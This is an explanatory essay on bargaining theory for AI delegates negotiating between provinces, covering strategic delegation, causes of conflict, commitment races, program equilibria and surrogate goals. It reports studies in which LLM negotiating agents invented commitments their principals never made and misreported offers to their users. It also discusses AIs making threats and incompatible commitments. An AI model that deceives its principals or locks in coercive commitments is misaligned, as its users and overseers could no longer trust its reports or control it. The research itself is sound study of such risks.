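AI delegates could exchange offers within seconds, which would almost eliminate the advantage of going first. But under Rubinstein's formula, speed wouldn't cancel a difference in patience. Only equally patient parties approach Nash's even split. If the west discounts the future at twice the east's daily rate, the east gets close to two thirds of the surplus however fast the offers come.

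Human bargainers depart from the formula. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that rationality, learning and fairness all influenced the outcome. A model that included a bias against inequitable offers fitted the data well.

Rubinstein's players also agree at once, which real governments rarely do. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let each party's payoff during a disagreement depend on what both parties do. The provinces might decide every month, for instance, whether to release water onto each other's fields. If the parties are patient enough, such talks can have several equilibria, some of them wasteful, and even fully rational parties who know everything about each other may delay agreement.

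### Appointing a delegate that wants the barrier less

So far, each delegate has valued the barrier as its province does. Suppose the eastern government instead appoints a delegate that values it at only 30. The delegates' surplus is then 30 + 50 − 60 = 20, and an equal division gives each delegate 10 by its own valuation. The east therefore pays 20 and the west pays 40. Since the barrier is really worth 50 to the east, it gains 30 while the west gains 10.

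Strategic delegation is economists' term for appointing a delegate whose preferences differ from one's own in order to get better terms. If the eastern delegate values the barrier at e and the western one at w, the east pays (60 + e − w)/2. Lowering e by 2 therefore saves the east 1, but if e + w falls below 60, there is no deal.

| East's delegate values barrier at | West's delegate values barrier at | East pays | East's true gain | West's true gain |
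|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 25 | 30 | No barrier | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the valuations add up to only 55, so the delegates see no deal worth making and the provinces lose a true surplus of 40. When the valuations add up to exactly 60, neither province can do better by changing its delegate alone, because a tougher one would refuse the deal and a softer one would pay more. But many pairs of valuations add up to 60, and the provinces disagree about which pair is best. If they appoint their delegates at the same time, the valuations can easily add up to less than 60.

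Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained why bargainers can gain by limiting their own freedom, so that "weakness is often strength". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to get it for $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he just says he won't pay more. But he can make an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays over $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

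A principal can use an agent instead of the bet. A company's board might authorise its buyer to spend up to $16,000 and then be unable to meet again for months. Or the principal can use an agent whose incentives differ from its own. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. A delegate that values the barrier at 30 is likewise stronger because its incentives differ from its province's.

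### Approval at home

Many negotiators can only sign a draft, which people at home must then approve. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes this as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with foreign counterparts while also having to satisfy people at home. The win-set is the set of all deals that would win approval at home. A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap, so large win-sets make agreement more likely. But a negotiator with a small win-set can often get better terms. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty would need the votes of 67 senators.

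Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, shows how such a limit changes the division when two otherwise equal negotiators use Rubinstein's procedure. In the barrier example, if the eastern legislature would approve any payment up to 35, the limit makes no difference, because the provinces would settle on 30 anyway. If it would approve at most 25, the east pays exactly 25. If the western legislature also caps its payment at 25, no deal can pass. A limit only rules out some deals, whereas a lower valuation changes what counts as an equal gain, so an eastern delegate that valued the barrier at 35 would pay only 22.5.

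Protection for a minority could have the same effect as a tough legislature. The eastern valley towns gain 65 from the barrier and must cover both the province's payment and any compensation for the fishing villages. If the law guaranteed the villages compensation of 40, the towns could afford only 25 for the barrier. By Harstad's reasoning, the west would then pay 35. The villages would have a net gain of 25, at the expense of the towns and the west.

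Harstad points out that when both countries can choose their own ratification limits, each is in effect demanding a minimum share, and they reach a deal only if the demands are compatible. Nash studied this game in 1953 and argued that if the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible, the outcome approaches an even split as the uncertainty disappears. If substantial uncertainty remains, both sides still have reason to demand more, and the talks may fail.

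Small win-sets also make promises less reliable, because a government may be unable to get an agreement approved at home. Putnam calls this involuntary defection and distinguishes it from breaking a promise for gain. The other side may find it hard to tell the two apart, especially since a government that wants to escape a deal can blame its legislature.

A divided population can be easier to reach a deal with than a united one. In an example of Putnam's, 45% of the people would accept deal A but not deal B, another 45% would accept B but not A, and the remaining 10% would accept either but prefer B. Each deal would win 55% against no agreement. If 90% accepted only A and the rest accepted both, B would fail with 10%. This is a reason for an AI delegate not to reduce the population's views to a single preferred option. A majority of the divided population prefers B to A, but a mandate to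 accept only B would rule out A, which the same population would also approve.

### Delegates in treaty negotiations

Researchers have worked out the effects of strategic delegation most fully for environmental treaties, where countries share a benefit but each would like the others to pay for it. Suppose, in Harstad's basic model, that each unit either of two countries contributes to a clean atmosphere is worth 10 to each country, and that contributing x units costs a country x²/2. Without a treaty, each contributes 10 units. With a treaty and honest negotiators, each contributes 20. Either country can hold its contribution to 10 by sending a delegate that sees every unit as costing 10 more than it does.

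| Delegates | First country's true gain | Second country's true gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 200 | 200 |
| Only the first is reluctant | 250 | 100 |
| Both reluctant | 150 | 150 |

Each country does better with a reluctant delegate whatever the other does, but when both send one, they get what they would have had without a treaty. Harstad notes that losing the treaty's entire gain is a feature of his model. In other models, delegation destroys only part of the gain.

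The damage depends partly on what happens when talks fail. *Delegation and threat in bargaining* (Segendorff, 1998) models two nations that appoint agents to negotiate over a public good, each picking an agent whose preferences differ from its own. Both nations do better than they would without negotiating if they decide their own contributions after a breakdown. They do worse if the agents decide, and may end up worse off than if they had never negotiated. A province that appoints a delegate indifferent to floods should therefore keep control of flood policy itself if the talks collapse.

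Arvaniti and Habla (2021), in *The Political Economy of Negotiating International Carbon Markets*, study delegates who keep control even if talks break down. Governments send delegates who care less about climate damage than the governments do. Cooperation still lowers total emissions, but it can leave one country worse off. Arvaniti and Habla calculate that bilateral carbon markets among China, the European Union and the United States would not benefit both sides, although agreements with fixed, non-tradable limits would. This is because a carbon market involves payments between countries, and the chance to receive them tempts governments to appoint delegates who care even less about the climate. If governments took back control after a breakdown, neither country could lose by entering the talks.

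A government sometimes gains by appointing a delegate who cares more about environmental damage than it does. In *Strategic delegation in the formation of modest international environmental agreements* (Spycher and Winkler, 2022), members of a modest treaty count only a fraction of the harm they do to one another. Once a government knows it will be a member, it can correct for this by appointing a greener delegate. If the fraction falls from 1 to 1/2, governments appoint delegates who are twice as concerned about the damage.

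Spycher and Winkler find that letting these delegates decide whether to join can produce the best possible outcome for the governments. Modest terms persuade every delegate to join, and the delegates' extra concern for the environment makes up for the modest terms. More authority helps here but hurts in Segendorff's model, so what a delegate has authority over seems to matter more than how much it has. A greener delegate can also make a country's promise believable. Harstad explains that a country tempted to break a treaty may benefit from handing compliance to someone who minds the cost less.

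### When toughness doesn't help

Strategic delegation works only if the other side can see the delegate's mandate and believes that it will last. Suppose the west doesn't know that the eastern delegate values the barrier at 30, and insists that the east pay 35. The delegate refuses a deal that would have gained the province 15. Schelling calls such an unseen commitment a needless surrender of flexibility. If the west knows the mandate but expects the eastern government to give in, it can wait for that government to give the delegate new instructions.

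Even a visible commitment may be reversible. In the house example, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the buyer's bet. Both sides can also commit themselves before learning that the other has done so. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, with each offer binding once signed. If their letters cross, they may be stuck with incompatible positions.

*International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith, 2022) models a foreign power that seeks concessions from a country before and after an election. Considering only the deal itself, the country's dovish leader would accept small, medium or large concessions, while the hawkish leader would refuse large ones. After the election, a hawk can renegotiate a large concession down to a small one because, unlike a dove, she can credibly threaten to leave the agreement.

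When voters consider what each leader could obtain after the election, this advantage changes how the hawk behaves in office. If she accepts the medium deal, she loses her electoral advantage, because neither leader could improve on that deal later. She may therefore refuse a deal that suits both countries, or even accept a large concession in the hope of winning and renegotiating. A dove facing the same voters has reason to hold out for the medium deal and can end up with better terms than the hawk. Melnick and Smith conclude that the supposed advantages of hawkish leaders and domestic constraints hold only under some voting conditions. An AI delegate doesn't stand for election, but the government that writes its mandate does, and might choose a tough delegate to impress voters.

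### When the delegate is software

A government normally has to choose a human envoy from the people available, but it could set a software delegate's valuation directly. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, analyse a related case, in which users enter private information into learning programs that then play a game repeatedly for them. In one example, two firms tell their programs what it costs to make each unit of a product. The true cost is 1/2, and if both firms report it honestly, each earns 1/36. If only one firm reports a cost of 3/8 instead, its program produces more, the rival's program responds by producing less, and the misreporting firm earns 1/32. But if both firms misreport strategically, they end up reporting 2/5 and earn only 1/50 each. In another of the paper's games, misreporting leaves both users better off.

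The programs see each other's moves but not the figures that the users entered. This suggests that toughness can work without visible mandates when delegates meet often, because each can learn from the other's conduct. Two provinces negotiating over a single barrier might not have enough time for that.

Current language models also don't follow a mandate as exactly as these theories assume. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, comparing agents that could consult a simulated user with agents that only had written preferences. Some agents presented a flexible preference to the other side as a fixed limit, inventing a commitment their principals had never made. In 14% of games with a user, agents also misbehaved towards the user, for instance by misreporting the other side's offer. This misbehaviour didn't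 correlate with results, so it doesn't appear to have been an effective bargaining tactic.

On the other hand, delegating to a program may help people stick to a plan. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* concludes from behavioural experiments that delegation seems to act as a commitment, because it stops people from changing course mid-game and reduces the effect of their emotions.

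Kolumbus and Nisan's model doesn't cover delegates that a rival can inspect or that a government can secretly replace, so any account of those effects is inference. Inspection could solve Schelling's problem of visibility. The eastern government could publish its delegate's program and mandate, and the west could run thousands of mock negotiations to check that the delegate never pays more than 25. But inspecting an honest delegate would also reveal that it could pay up to 50. Liu's rule-based agent lost its whole share of the surplus after stating its limit, and a province that expects inspection would have a similar reason to set a tougher limit beforehand.

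Secret replacement would undermine the commitment again. A board that can't meet for months can't change its buyer's instructions in that time, but a ministry could update its software in a minute. If the west expects an update, it has little reason to yield to the published version. The east could even display a delegate that values the barrier at 50, wait for the west to fix an honest mandate, and then substitute one that values it at 10. The west would need some assurance, perhaps a cryptographic proof, that the program it was negotiating with was the one it had inspected.

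Precise control over delegates' valuations could also make breakdowns more likely. If the east believes that the western delegate values the barrier at 50, it gains most by setting its own delegate's valuation just above 10. Suppose it chooses 11, but the western figure turns out to be 48. The sum is 59, below the 60 needed for a deal, so the provinces lose the whole surplus because of a small error. A government choosing among human politicians could rarely get so close to that minimum.

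Strategic delegation also makes it harder for residents to check that a delegate represents them. Eastern residents who looked up their delegate's valuation would find 30, although the barrier is worth 50 to them. They couldn't tell from the figure alone whether the government had understated their interests to get a better price or had ignored the valley towns. If the government published the true figure to reassure them, the west would see it too.

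## Why delegates may fight over what they could share

If the barrier talks fail, the provinces gain nothing, but neither attacks the other. Other disputes can lead to a fight. Suppose both provinces claim a reservoir worth 100, and either could try to take it by blockade, trade war or armed force. Each has an even chance of winning, and fighting would cost each side 10. A fight is therefore worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each province, so both would do better with any split that gives each side more than 40.

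Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that most accounts of war never explain why the two sides fight instead of agreeing on a division. Fighting destroys 20 whoever wins, so before a fight there is always some division that both sides would prefer to it. This is true even if one side is much stronger. If the east had an 80% chance of winning, the range of such divisions would shift to give the east between 70 and 90.

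Now suppose each province believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each values a fight at 70 − 10 = 60 and demands at least that much. The demands add up to 120, so no split satisfies both.

### Fearon's three causes

Overconfidence alone doesn't explain why rational parties would fight. The two provinces can't both have a 70% chance of winning, and Fearon, following Harsanyi, argues that rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. If they disagree, at least one must know something that the other doesn't. They could share what they know and save the 20, but each wants a good deal, so it has a motive to misstate what it knows.

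Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe what Japan might say about the quality of its troops, and revealing its war plan would have made Japan less likely to win.

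Private information can cause a fight even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose the east can make one final demand, and a fight would cost the west either 10 or 40, with equal probability. Only the west knows which. The west would accept a demand for 60 in either case, because that leaves it 40, the most it could expect from a fight. A demand for 90 leaves it 10, which it would accept only if its cost is 40. Demanding 90 therefore gives the east 90 half the time and a fight worth 40 the other half, an average of 65. The east does best to demand 90 and accept an even chance of a fight. Asking the west about its costs wouldn't help, since it would answer 10 in either case. The west could make its answer more convincing by doing something expensive, such as mobilising troops, but Fearon points out that such signals can raise the risk of war.

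A second cause of fighting is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal they both like. Suppose whichever province attacks first wins 65% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth 55, so each province needs at least 55 to accept peace, but there is only 100 to share. Both would still prefer an even split to a fight in which neither has the advantage, but without someone to enforce the split, neither can trust the other to keep to it.

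Changes in power create a similar problem. Say the reservoir yields 100 a year for three years, and a fight settles who gets all the remaining yield. The odds are even this year, but from next year the east will win 90% of the time. Splitting the water evenly would give each side 150 in total, while fighting now is worth only 150 − 10 = 140. But next year, the west could expect just 20 − 10 = 10 from a fight over the last two years, so it would accept a deal that gave the east almost everything. Even if the east gave up all of this year's 100, the west would end up with about 110. The west therefore attacks now to avoid the settlement it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect the east to attack. Fearon notes that the rising side may prefer to give away some of its new strength to avoid this.

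*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the period before advanced AI arrives, and treats the commitment problem as the more serious of the two. A jurisdiction that expected its neighbour to gain a decisive system next year would be in the west's position.

Fearon's last cause is that the parties may be unable to divide what they are fighting over. He finds this less convincing because they can usually compensate each other with money, bring in other issues or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without a war. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. If the provinces drew lots for the whole reservoir, each could expect 50 on average, which is more than the 40 it could expect from fighting. But the loser would have nothing and could still expect 40 from a fight, so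 it would need some reason to respect the draw.

Fearon treats each state as a single rational actor. He sets aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of war while citizens suffer the harm, although he thinks these cases matter a lot in practice. A badly written mandate could recreate this problem. If neither delegate's mandate counted the harm from fighting, each would value a fight at 50, and an exactly even split would be the only deal both could accept.

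### The case for cheaper deals

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal that suited them both. In practice, it takes time and money to find the other party, negotiate terms and enforce them. Economists call these transaction costs. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could remove most of them.

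In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent quotes a price for diesel fumes on that street, and the truck's agent either pays it or takes another road. In another, homeowners deal with a developer through a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone gets the same price, so owners who overstate their minimum risk losing the sale without raising their own payment. Krier also expects agents to help people who each have little at stake. Ten thousand residents near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting its emissions.

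Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect agents to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, and argue that cheaper ways to learn people's preferences, enforce contracts and verify identities would make new kinds of market possible. But they also expect congestion and obscured prices, and treat the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, is more confident and describes AI as already collapsing these costs.

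Negotiation that takes little time or effort would help with some of the problems Fearon describes. Delegates could trade water by the hour and add electricity and fishing rights to the deal, and so divide a reservoir that human negotiators would treat as indivisible. They could also monitor compliance continuously.

Krier writes mainly about agents for individuals. He suggests that agents could be grouped by neighbourhood or city, but mentions disputes between states only as something the approach might help with one day. His framework also relies on a state, because a court has to make the trucking company pay for its fumes if it refuses. Two provinces of the same country may have such a court above them, but two countries often don't. Krier also accepts that a society must first decide whether people have a right to pollute or a right to clean air, and leaves that choice to democratic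 politics. But the parties to a territorial dispute usually disagree about the initial rights themselves.

The economist Daron Acemoglu has raised a related objection, that people with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, because nobody can enforce a contract against the state. Krier calls this a tricky challenge and offers two countermeasures. Public, priced agreements would make expropriation and bribery more visible and so more politically damaging, and automated auditing could strengthen the institutions that restrain governments. These are plausible checks on a government that answers to its own citizens, but they would do less to protect a neighbouring country, whose residents can't vote that government out. Its voters might also reward it for breaking an unpopular treaty.

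Private information also limits what bargaining can achieve, even when bargaining takes little effort. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites a 1983 result by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that when bargainers have private information, no procedure can in general both make honesty worthwhile and secure every beneficial deal. One of two provinces can move a common price far more than one homeowner among hundreds can, so it has much more to gain by exaggerating.

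### Enforcement without a court

AI systems might be able to bind themselves to agreements. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* sketches a future in which the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them will dominate, and AI-enabled commitments and third parties help enforce the deal. Agreeing this early would help with the shift in power described above, because before either province knows whose strength will grow, both have reason to want insurance against being the weaker one. The agreement would still have to hold after they find out.

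The two sides could also merge their delegates into one jointly designed successor and give it control of the reservoir. If it supplied each province with 50 a year, the east couldn't break the arrangement next year, because it would no longer have a separate delegate that could do so. Each side would need to check the successor's design and confirm that the other hadn't kept its old system in reserve. Residents of both provinces would need some assurance that the two AI systems hadn't designed a successor to suit themselves.

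Parties that merge still have to bargain over how much weight their successor gives to each population, and that one choice affects every later decision. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists the written specification of a jointly trained successor among the things that AIs might bargain over. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. One AI demands a 50% share in a successor's values, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it.

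### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied commitments of this kind since at least 2004, when Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

The reservoir with a first-strike advantage is a simple case. The table lists the east's payoff and then the west's.

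| | West refrains | West attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **East refrains** | 50, 50 | 25, 55 |
| **East attacks** | 55, 25 | 40, 40 |

Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so without commitments both attack and get 40. Suppose instead that each submits this program: "Refrain if the other program is identical to this one. Otherwise, attack." The programs match, so both refrain and each side gets 50. Neither side gains by switching to a different program. If the east secretly switches to one that always attacks, the west's program detects the difference and attacks too, so the east gets only 40.

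The same method can support many other deals. If attacking first brings no advantage, the east could submit "Take 58 if the other program accepts 42; otherwise, fight". The west's best reply is to accept, since 42 is better than the 40 it would get from fighting. But the west could submit the same program with the roles reversed, and then the east's best reply would be to accept 42. If both sides submit the program that favours them, they fight. Programs solve the problem of trust, but they can enforce a greedy deal as well as a fair one, and they leave open which split the parties will choose. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* makes the same point about transparency, which can help AIs avoid conflict but can also make aggressive commitments more believable and so more tempting.

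### Races to commit first

The first driver to commit wins a game of Chicken. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences may therefore rush to commit before they have thought things through. Such agents readily make threats they expect to work and give in to threats they believe. Clock time matters less than what each agent knows. An agent yields to commitments it learned about before making its own, so it can lose by learning too much too soon.

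Two AIs could also make incompatible commitments before either learns of the other's, as with Schelling's crossed letters. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, each AI binds a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and because verification is delayed, neither discovers the conflict until it is too late to avoid it.

Delegates with good intentions can still fight. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies. One considers any demand above the Nash solution to be bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later, they meet and fight an all-out war. In the barrier talks with a legal minimum on the east's payment, the two solutions differed by only 6.7. An eastern delegate committed to the Nash solution and a western delegate committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would each consider the other's demand unfair, and would leave the barrier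 unbuilt over that difference.

One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that people can't make lifelong commitments at will, whereas an AI might do so by altering its code, and that some AIs could be harder to retaliate against. He concedes that he isn't certain the problem is large. His argument depends on agents that give in to any credible threat, however it arose. Two neighbouring provinces negotiate all the time, so their delegates would have reputations to protect and therefore reason to be more stubborn.

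### A model of bargaining with commitments

DiGiovanni's model describes how such a clash could develop between two AIs, Alice and Bob. It divides their interaction at time T, the first moment when each knows the single program the other has committed to.

Before T, each agent can do three kinds of thing:

- **Commit:** it can bind itself to a complete program or just to part of one, such as never accepting less than 50%. It can also hand its remaining decisions to a successor.
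- **Control information:** it can open or close channels, such as a trusted server, that would tell it what the other has committed to.
- **Prepare:** it can think about strategy or develop better ways to make and verify commitments.

After T, the programs bargain. Each credibly reports what it demands and what it will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If they aren't, as when Alice has locked in a demand for 50% and Bob for 70%, each carries out its fallback plan, which may be to walk away or fight.

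A program can make a fixed demand or base its demand on the other program. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise, she accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree.

The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that nobody has private information, which removes the two causes of conflict that Fearon considers most important. It also leaves out third parties, reputation and the choices of human developers. DiGiovanni still thinks the agents might fight, and explains why in *Taboo “equilibrium”* by examining three ways Bob might try to avoid a clash.

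Bob could look at Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice can anticipate this and write a program that demands more if he looks, since someone who looks first is probably willing to adapt. Suppose her program demands 55 of the 100 if Bob has looked. He then gets 45 for certain by looking. If he instead commits to demanding 50 without looking, he gets 50 if her program demands only half in that case. If her program demands 55 regardless, they fight, and the fight is worth 40 to him. Committing without looking is the better bet whenever he thinks her program is more likely than not to demand only half if he hasn't looked.

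Alternatively, Bob could commit without looking but include a clause that lowers his demand if it conflicts with Alice's. The same difficulty arises, because Alice has a reason to demand more from any program with such a clause. Bob therefore leaves the clause out if he is willing to risk a conflict.

Finally, Bob could hope that Alice reasons as he does, so that if he chooses a fair demand, she will too. DiGiovanni doubts that capable agents will be similar enough for this to work. Even if two agents accept the same theory of rational choice, they may model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts.

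This is why DiGiovanni doesn't assume a Nash equilibrium, in which each party's strategy is the best response to what the other actually does. Much of bargaining theory, including Rubinstein's model, predicts behaviour by finding an equilibrium. But to respond to Alice's actual program, Bob would need to know it or guess it correctly, and he may prefer not to find out. DiGiovanni argues that Alice couldn't be sure how to predict Bob from his past behaviour, because the record would come mostly from less important negotiations and from a time when the agents held different beliefs. Fearon's rational states should agree once they share their information, but in DiGiovanni's view the available facts don't settle what an agent ought to believe about another's strategy.

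DiGiovanni therefore proposes asking what agents would plausibly believe about each other and what they would do given those beliefs. This is a sensible way to explain how bargaining could break down, but it doesn't estimate how often that would happen. He also stresses that conflict isn't inevitable.

The model may also exaggerate how severe conflicts would be. In a comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a reader suggests commitments that limit the damage from overlapping demands. Suppose each side insists on 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each round of punishment prompts a smaller one, and each side ends up with 47%. This wastes 6% of the resource, compared with 20% in the fight over the reservoir.

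### Making failure less costly

If delegates can't be sure of reaching a deal, they might at least agree to make failure less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. They can adopt one without agreeing on what is fair.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives simulated conflict as an example. The provinces bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but if their demands clash, they run a simulated war and honour its result. With even odds, each side expects 50 from the simulation and 40 from a real fight.

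Another example is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that a principal gives its delegate to draw threats away from what the principal cares about. Suppose the western delegate demands 10 from the east and threatens to open its sluices if the east refuses. Opening them would cost the west 5 and do 20 of damage to eastern fields. The eastern government makes its delegate treat the west burning 5 of its own money as just as bad as the flood. The west can now threaten to burn the money instead.

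| Outcome | East's real loss | West's real gain |
|---|---|---|
| East's delegate pays | 10 | 10 |
| Delegate refuses, west opens the sluices | 20 | −5 |
| Delegate refuses, west burns the money | 0 | −5 |

Suppose the delegate gives in to either threat half the time, and the west always carries out its threat when refused. The east's expected loss then falls from 15 to 5 if the west switches threats, but the west expects to gain 2.5 whichever threat it makes. To give the west a reason to switch, the delegate can care very slightly more about the money than about the flood, and so give in slightly more often when the money is threatened.

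A surrogate goal works only under demanding conditions:

- **Credibility:** the west must believe that the delegate really minds the money being burned. If it suspects that the delegate will laugh off the new threat, it will go back to the sluices.
- **Separate targets:** the west shouldn't be able to threaten both goals at once. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* warns that it might do so anyway to make its threat as large as possible.
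- **Comparable threats:** the east has to judge which threat the west would find more attractive. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, identifies private information about this as a key obstacle.
- **Unchanged demands:** neither side should bargain harder because failure has become less costly.

The last condition is hard to satisfy. If a simulated fight is worth 50 to each province, neither has an obvious reason to accept less than 50, although either would previously have accepted 41. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still working out how a party could prove that its demands hadn't risen. It distinguishes two tests. A party passes the first if it makes the same demand whether or not the other side joins the scheme, and the second if it makes the demand it would have made had it known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. A delegate that always demands 60 passes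 the first test, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 when expecting a real fight.

The parties might also prefer different improvements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues proposed renegotiation programs in a 2024 paper to address this. In the dispute over the successor's values, each AI keeps its original demand, but adds that if the demands clash and the other side also has a renegotiation program, both will try to take over without using a doomsday device. DiGiovanni argues that this can't be exploited the way Bob's softer clause could, because a party that raises its demand in response to the offer no longer qualifies for it. He and his colleagues prove that agents would individually choose such programs, and that none would end up worse off than if it had conceded completely. The proof relies on assumptions about the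 agents' beliefs and their ability to verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances. The Center on Long-Term Risk is now re-examining those assumptions.

A surrogate goal is also politically difficult for a population, because residents would sometimes see their delegate hand over 10 to stop a rival from burning its own money. A government might struggle to defend that payment at an election, and if its legislature could veto it, the west would have little reason to trust the surrogate goal.

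### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues ran what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026). They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. Its ordinary threat is to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant, and its surrogate threat is to burn the same amount. Each scenario also had a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. A model with a well-implemented surrogate goal should give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary one, and ignore the pointless one.

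They tried four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples. The third used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat and respond to the translation. The model saw only the translation when it decided how to respond, so it couldn't be influenced by knowing that the threat was harmless to its user. The fourth was the same procedure with a model trained to translate.

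Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method was almost as good, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other situations where someone's money might burn but no threat was involved, it changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points, and the simple prompt by more than 10 when the models answered without reasoning first.

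The results show that surrogate goals can be implemented in real language models, but the test was far simpler than a negotiation between provinces. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old and could only give in or refuse. No opponent chose between the two threats or had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues also had to instruct the models not to give in to pointless threats before adding a surrogate goal, because even strong models often gave in to those as readily as to real ones. A delegate with that weakness would be easy to exploit with or without a surrogate goal.

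### Verification and timing

Whether delegates would share the reservoir or fight over it depends partly on whether they can verify each other's commitments. If they can't, a province whose power is growing has no way to reassure its neighbour, and two countries have no substitute for the court in Krier's framework. But delegates also have less reason to race to commit, because the other side won't yield to a commitment it can't see. Verification therefore makes both the best and the worst outcomes more likely.

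Credibility would have to cover more than a delegate's code. After a simulated war, the losing government must actually give up the reservoir, and the west needs to know that the east won't replace its delegate the next morning. DiGiovanni assumes full credibility and doubts that relaxing this assumption would much change which remedies look most promising. That is more plausible for AIs that control their own resources than for delegates whose governments can overrule them.

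If delegates can make verifiable commitments, the timing matters a lot. Delegates that commit before learning each other's limits and ideas of fairness may lock in incompatible demands. This can happen even if they lack the tendency to escalate that some language models have shown in simulated crises. If they learn these things first, they can write conditional promises that protect both sides.

Jurisdictions are likely to commit early without meaning to. A legislature normally debates and approves a mandate before talks start, when it knows least about the other side, and may be unable to revise it quickly. It could instead tell its delegate to study the rival's mandate before fixing any demands. But then the rival, like Alice, would have a reason to demand more, because it would know that the delegate will look first.

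## Tests of whether a model can speak for a population

Even a delegate that commits at the right moment will serve its province badly if its mandate misstates what residents want. To test whether a model can work out people's preferences, researchers collect real people's answers or votes and hide some of them. They give the model a profile of each person, which may contain a few facts, such as age and education, or the person's answers to hundreds of other questions. The model predicts the hidden answers, and the researchers count how many it gets right. They often use the term "digital twin" for a model that answers as one particular person.

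### What a score is worth

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), digital twins with full profiles scored 0.748 across 164 outcomes, and random guessing scored 0.629. But a model given an empty profile scored 0.734, and one given just 14 demographic facts scored 0.746. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore came from what the model had already learned about how people generally answer, and the rest of the profile added almost nothing to the demographics.

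A perfect score isn't a realistic target, because people don't always give the same answer twice. *Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark on which digital twins got 72% of the hidden answers right, which was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. It also cites a less favorable assessment, in which the correlation between twins' answers and people's was only about 0.2 on average. Accuracy can be high even when correlation is low. If 80% of a province wants flood protection, a model that always predicts "yes" is right 80% of the time but can't tell supporters from opponents.

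Better use of a person's profile makes predictions somewhat more accurate. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaces the full survey transcript with a learned guide to which past answers matter for which question. This raised a small model's exact accuracy from 0.573 to 0.623 in one survey wave and from 0.558 to 0.626 in another. The guide also shows which answers led to each prediction, so a resident could in principle see why a delegate predicts that they oppose the barrier.

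### Individuals and totals

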